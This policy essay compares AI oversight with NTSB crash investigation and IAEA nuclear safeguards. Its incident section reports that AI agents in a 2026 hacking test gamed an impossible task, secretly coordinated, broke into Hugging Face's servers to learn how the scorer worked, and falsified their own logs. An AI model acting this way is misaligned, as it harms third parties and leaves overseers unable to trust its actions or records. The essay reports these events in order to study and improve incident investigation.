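The NRC also estimates how close each incident came to melting the core. Suppose a plant loses outside power, its backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and its last means of cooling fails one time in 100. The chance of a meltdown is one in 100,000. If the generators happen to be out for repair that day, the chance is one in 100. The two events look the same from outside, but the second is a thousand times more likely to cause a meltdown and deserves most of the investigators' attention. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a frontier model, because nobody has reliable failure rates for its safeguards.

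### Proposals for an AI version

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat, such as a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then examine the model and the company's documents, find the cause and order every relevant developer to make changes.

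This definition of an incident is clever because it covers near misses and spares staff from guessing whether an event "could plausibly" lead to disaster, as an earlier OECD definition required. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega responds that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

Unlike the NTSB in aviation, Ortega's agency would both investigate incidents and order the remedies. That would make it harder to ignore, but it would also have to investigate its own past orders. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, favours keeping the roles separate. It warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them, and it cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators.

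The United States has already tried a version of the NTSB for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Gary Peters compared the two at a hearing of the U.S. Senate committee he chaired. But President Biden had created the board by executive order, it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the board was vital to national security, according to ExecutiveGov. A bipartisan bill reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, would establish a new board that also covers AI. Because the new board would be created by statute, it would at least be harder to abolish.

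### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this was outside their task.

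OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the closest thing so far to a crash investigation for AI.

| | NTSB after an airline crash | METR's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The law requires an investigation | OpenAI issued an invitation |
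| Scope | Whatever bears on the cause | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI set |
| Access | Can enter sites, test wreckage and issue subpoenas | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, supplied by OpenAI; no use of the main model |
| Resources | 416 employees in September 2025, for all its cases | Three people, six days on site |
| Independence | A public agency with its own budget | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing |
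| Publication | The law requires a public report | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Follow-up | Recommendations, with a deadline for the government's reply | Remedies were out of scope |

The staff figure comes from the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. According to another NTSB budget document, more than 1,000 domestic investigations are under way, so no single case gets close to the whole staff.

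METR's team did better in practice than the table suggests. OpenAI extended the planned two days on site to six and supplied more data when the team pointed out gaps. The team could also state whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. It published 44 days after the period it studied. The NTSB often takes more than a year, and an AI company might replace a model twice in that time.

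The review's worst problem was its narrow scope. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July, but the team could investigate neither. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), compared the review to a crash investigation in which the wreckage had already been destroyed. That is a little harsh, since the team thought it had over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, but he was right about the time and about who set the terms.

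METR's team also left out why the safeguards failed, which is the question most relevant to preventing a repeat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses that question, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, but the team did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only the account of OpenAI and the advisers it chose.

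Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need Boeing's goodwill to get access to a crash site, Wijk and colleagues needed a company to invite them in. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Can investigators find the cause?

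When an aircraft part breaks, investigators can often find the fracture, and the FAA can order airlines to replace every similar part. The cause of an AI failure may lie in the model's training, whose effects are spread across billions of weights. One researcher suggested that OpenAI's agents cooperated so readily because the company had trained them to work with other agents, but testing this was out of scope. Retraining might remove the behaviour, or it might only teach the model to show it less often when someone is checking. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and notes that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself.

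Crash investigators, however, usually look beyond the broken part and ask who inspected it, what the manual said and why nobody noticed the fault. Such questions can be answered for AI too. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets could not be attacked in the required way, a shared internal tool let supposedly isolated agents communicate, and nobody stopped them for days. A developer could fix all of these problems without understanding the model's weights, but the fixes would not change the model's tendency to cheat.

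Investigators may also fail to reproduce a failure, because models behave partly at random. But a developer can rerun a saved model many times in a copy of the same situation, which is impossible with a crashed airliner. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 reruns give a 95% chance of seeing it. Reconstructing hundreds of agents that influence one another would be much harder, and it requires access to the model. OpenAI had locked away the main model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

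Software also leaves detailed logs. METR's team could read what the agents wrote to themselves as they decided to join the attack, which is more than a cockpit recorder reveals about a pilot. But the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. An AI system's logs therefore need to be kept where the system can't write to them.

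The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The NTSB also relies on interested parties, but its staff can check a manufacturer's calculations. METR's team could check only a fraction of more than a thousand pages of machine-written analysis, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

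Some harms never produce an obvious incident. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in fifty could run for years without any applicant knowing. Epidemiology, which looks for patterns across many cases, is a better model for such harms than accident investigation. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but the Federation of American Scientists considers them better suited to public accountability than to government use.

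The most serious objection to relying on learning from failures is that humanity may not recover from the first catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system permanently escaping human control. Investigators could learn from plane crashes because each killed at most several hundred people and left everyone else able to study it.

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to learn from alone, so the nuclear industry also studies near misses, the smaller failures that could combine into a severe accident. The Hugging Face attack was harmful, but the harm was bearable and the attack gave early warning of the dangers of groups of agents. Learning from such incidents works while models fail visibly. A more capable model that behaved well until an attempt to cause harm was likely to succeed would produce no near misses to study, so investigation cannot replace safeguards that are in place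 beforehand.

### Eighty-five close calls

The collision over Washington in January 2025 shows that reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. From October 2021 to December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times, about twice a month. The FAA had the data but left the helicopter route open.

The NTSB called the design of the airspace an "intolerable" risk and issued urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Progress then slowed. In February 2026 the NTSB complained that a House bill would leave many of its recommendations undone, including a requirement for cockpit equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation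 safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) described a months-long standoff over competing measures that was still unresolved in July. AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that lawmakers announced a compromise bill on 7 December that would require such equipment in crowded airspace. Congress took nearly two years to get that far, even though aviation has some of the best investigators of any industry.

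### What the law requires of AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, since it injured nobody and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A similar aviation rule would have missed most of the 85 close calls.

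New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither state has an independent body with the NTSB's power to collect evidence and publish what it finds.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. The developer itself must investigate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find, though the code asks more of developers of the largest models. When a model causes an incident, the European Commission can decide whether to step in.

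Several bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. One from July, described by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, would make companies preserve model weights and activity records after certain incidents, much as airlines must preserve wreckage. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, describes his bill to have dangerous capabilities, as well as actual incidents, reported to the Commerce Secretary. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel open to developers and the public, but it would also override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for offering whistleblowers no protection. An engineer at an AI company would have to file a report without knowing in advance what protection it brings, unlike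 a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA.

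## International inspection: the IAEA as a model

The regimes described so far apply only within national borders. The NRC has no authority over reactors in China, and a US law would not bind a Chinese AI company. A government that makes its own developers slow down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Most states address a similar worry about nuclear weapons by letting foreign inspectors count their uranium and plutonium.

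### How safeguards work

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Most of its safeguards agreements are with states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons (IAEA 2015). These agreements are legally binding and require the states to place all their nuclear material under safeguards.

Each state tells the agency how its facilities are designed and sends an itemised list of the nuclear material in each one, giving its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors then visit to check the list, take samples and read the operating records. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes the cameras and seals they leave behind, which show whether anyone has moved or opened something between visits. The agency also keeps a running account for each part of a plant:

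material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the answer would be zero, but real measurements are slightly off. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year would appear to have lost 8 kg if its instruments read 1% too low at the exit.

The IAEA calls eight kilograms a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The quantities below come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and the detection times come from IAEA training slides.

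| Material | Significant quantity | Agency aims to detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Typical reactor fuel is about 4% uranium-235, so 75 kg of the isotope is contained in nearly two tonnes of uranium, which a bomb-maker would still have to enrich. Inspectors therefore have more time to detect that it is missing.

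If a state's accounts don't balance or it refuses access, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

A state's declarations can be correct and still leave out a secret programme. In 1991 inspectors uncovered one in Iraq, where they had been checking declared material for years. According to the US Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. The agency now evaluates each state as a whole, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, including a database of news, research papers and company announcements that is updated twice a day. A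 state hiding a programme has to keep all of these consistent. The IAEA does this for 190 states with a core group of over 275 inspectors.

The IAEA inspects the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers much more lightly. They volunteer facilities for inspection, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's conclusions about them cover only selected sites. The five include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

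Safeguards also don't prevent reactor meltdowns. The IAEA publishes safety standards, sends expert teams to countries that invite them and helps coordinate emergency responses, but this work is largely advisory. National regulators decide whether a plant may run. An international body that enforced safety rules on AI companies would have a power that the IAEA doesn't have over reactors.

### What a chip inspector would count

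The case for an "IAEA for AI" is strongest when it starts with advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that governments can control chips in ways they can't control data and algorithms. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), thinks this supply chain would be much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms treaties, concluded in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than problems inspectors had already handled, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

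Brundage's agency would know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips had gone missing and audit the biggest AI systems against minimum standards. It would need a neutral, international staff whose findings nearly everyone trusted. Governments would not have to agree about much, since almost nobody wants AI to escape control or help terrorists make a biological weapon. If each government could see that the others were meeting the standards, none would have to abandon caution to keep up.

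An inspector could record serial numbers at the factory, follow the chips through customs and compare them with the data centre's inventory. The next step is to work out what those chips could have trained:

computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieved 40% of that in practice. A site with 100,000 chips would cross the limit in 29 days. A violator who went undetected for 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, and one who went undetected for a year would need about 8,000. These chip counts would be the equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The longer inspectors take to detect a violation, the smaller the stockpiles they must be able to find.

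Chips emit no radiation, but they use electricity and give off heat, which makes a large cluster hard to hide from a power company or a satellite with a thermal camera. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts. A cluster of 8,000 draws about 11 megawatts and looks like any other data centre.

Even a perfect chip count gives only an upper limit on how much training took place, because the same chips can also answer customers' questions. To find out how the chips were used, inspectors would need the operator's records, tamper-proof monitoring equipment or people inside the company. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a later article in AI Frontiers, favours people, arguing that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major companies instead of waiting for futuristic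 technology. Such auditors could settle this, but each government would have to let outsiders see its companies' most valuable secrets.

The limit would also go out of date. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a model with the same ability would need an eighth as much, and 1,000 chips could train it in a year. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Nuclear inspectors have much less of this problem, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

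Copying is a worse problem for inspectors. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that a thief could carry in a pocket. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that whoever has the weights can cheaply remove a model's guardrails with further training. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so counting chips could warn other countries that someone was about to build a dangerous model but would be nearly useless for finding the copies afterwards.

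### The case against, and some replies

In June 2023, soon after OpenAI's leaders proposed such an agency, *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) replied that states act together only once they agree on what a danger is and that it is credible. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) similarly argued that Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI threatened human existence.

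That was a fair description of 2023. Since then OpenAI's agents have attacked another company without instructions to do so, which is far from an existential catastrophe but makes loss of control less hypothetical. The nuclear consensus also formed more slowly and less neatly than this argument implies. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out that it took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA, and that several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading. Her *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes Eisenhower's proposal as partly a bid for leadership and partly a way to make nuclear technology respectable. Governments could begin building an AI agency before they fully agreed about the danger, though it would probably be weak.

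Röhrlich also disputes Klyman and Piliero's claim, a common one, that "hard lines" separate the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from spent fuel have no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. But France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel, and some research reactors have run on bomb-grade uranium. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line was, and that states settled it by negotiation. They adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

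She is right about the history, and it removes one reason to think an AI agreement is impossible. But a negotiated line for AI would still be hard to check. Once states had settled on 20% as the boundary of highly enriched uranium, an inspector could take a sample and measure it. No instrument gives a comparable reading for "able to help a novice build a biological weapon", and the closest tests have the weaknesses described earlier, including that models can recognise when they are being tested.

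Afina and Lewis's technical objection is that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, while software doesn't. The IAEA's method of evaluating whole states offers a partial answer, because much of it doesn't depend on radioactivity. Krawec looked for an AI version of 24 of the agency's tools. She rates a public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She gives voluntary reporting by companies a middle rating, and compulsory hardware inventories a low one because they need a central body with the power to demand them. But the more feasible tools depend on those inventories. The IAEA uses public information largely to test what states have declared, and without declarations, researchers would have much less to check against the database.

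Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, doubt that anyone can control the supply of chips for long. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and export controls give them a stronger incentive to try. This is a serious problem for a scheme that denies chips to a rival, but less so for one that counts them, because inspectors could count Chinese-made chips too if China let them into its factories.

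Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, which summarises Stewart's article, also mentions the dominant role of private companies. This seems to me the weakest objection in principle, since private firms own many nuclear plants and the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which oblige the firms to comply. But a government can declare only what it knows, so it would first need a domestic regulator that could make AI companies report.

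Enforcement is harder. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) compares the IAEA with the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. When that body found Syria in violation, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so either could block action against itself. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on standards organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO audits national regulators, and the FAA can stop airlines from a country with poor oversight from adding flights to the United States. Making market access depend on an audit could work well on small countries, but much less well on the two largest AI powers.

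### Iran in 2025

Iran has been through the whole process. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there. The IAEA investigated, and its board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and from 2021 it cut back the inspectors' access.

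The agency could still estimate that in mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation, the inspectors left, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

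Brundage supports an IAEA for AI, but notes that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody disputed the agency's main findings. Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which seals and cameras cannot record. He expects the same "last mile" problem with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research down.

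The war was not simply a failure of inspection, though. Brundage thinks it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2016 deal had still been in force, and a government, not an inspector, ended American participation. The inspectors mainly provided warning time, and there may be much less of that with AI. Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes could take hours or even seconds, though he adds that nobody knows. An annual evaluation would be no use against changes that fast, but it might be enough for a training run that needs a new data centre and months of computing.

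### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. At the same summit, both sides called on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

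Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States set a nuclear precedent for sharing safety technology when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. But Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them can expose secrets. A good test for dangerous AI abilities may well be one of these more complex technologies.

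The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent went further the next day, describing an agreement that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency's account, which Xiong edited, includes Xi's general call but no agreement on military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In any case, it would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved,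 and an outsider could not tell that officer from one who had thought about it.

All this is closer to a Cold War hotline than to the IAEA. Governments decide what to report through an incident channel, whereas IAEA safeguards exist to detect what they might leave out. Neither country has announced plans to declare its data centres to the other, let alone admit inspectors to count the chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, monitoring TSMC will reveal less about Chinese AI, and inspections will require Beijing's consent.
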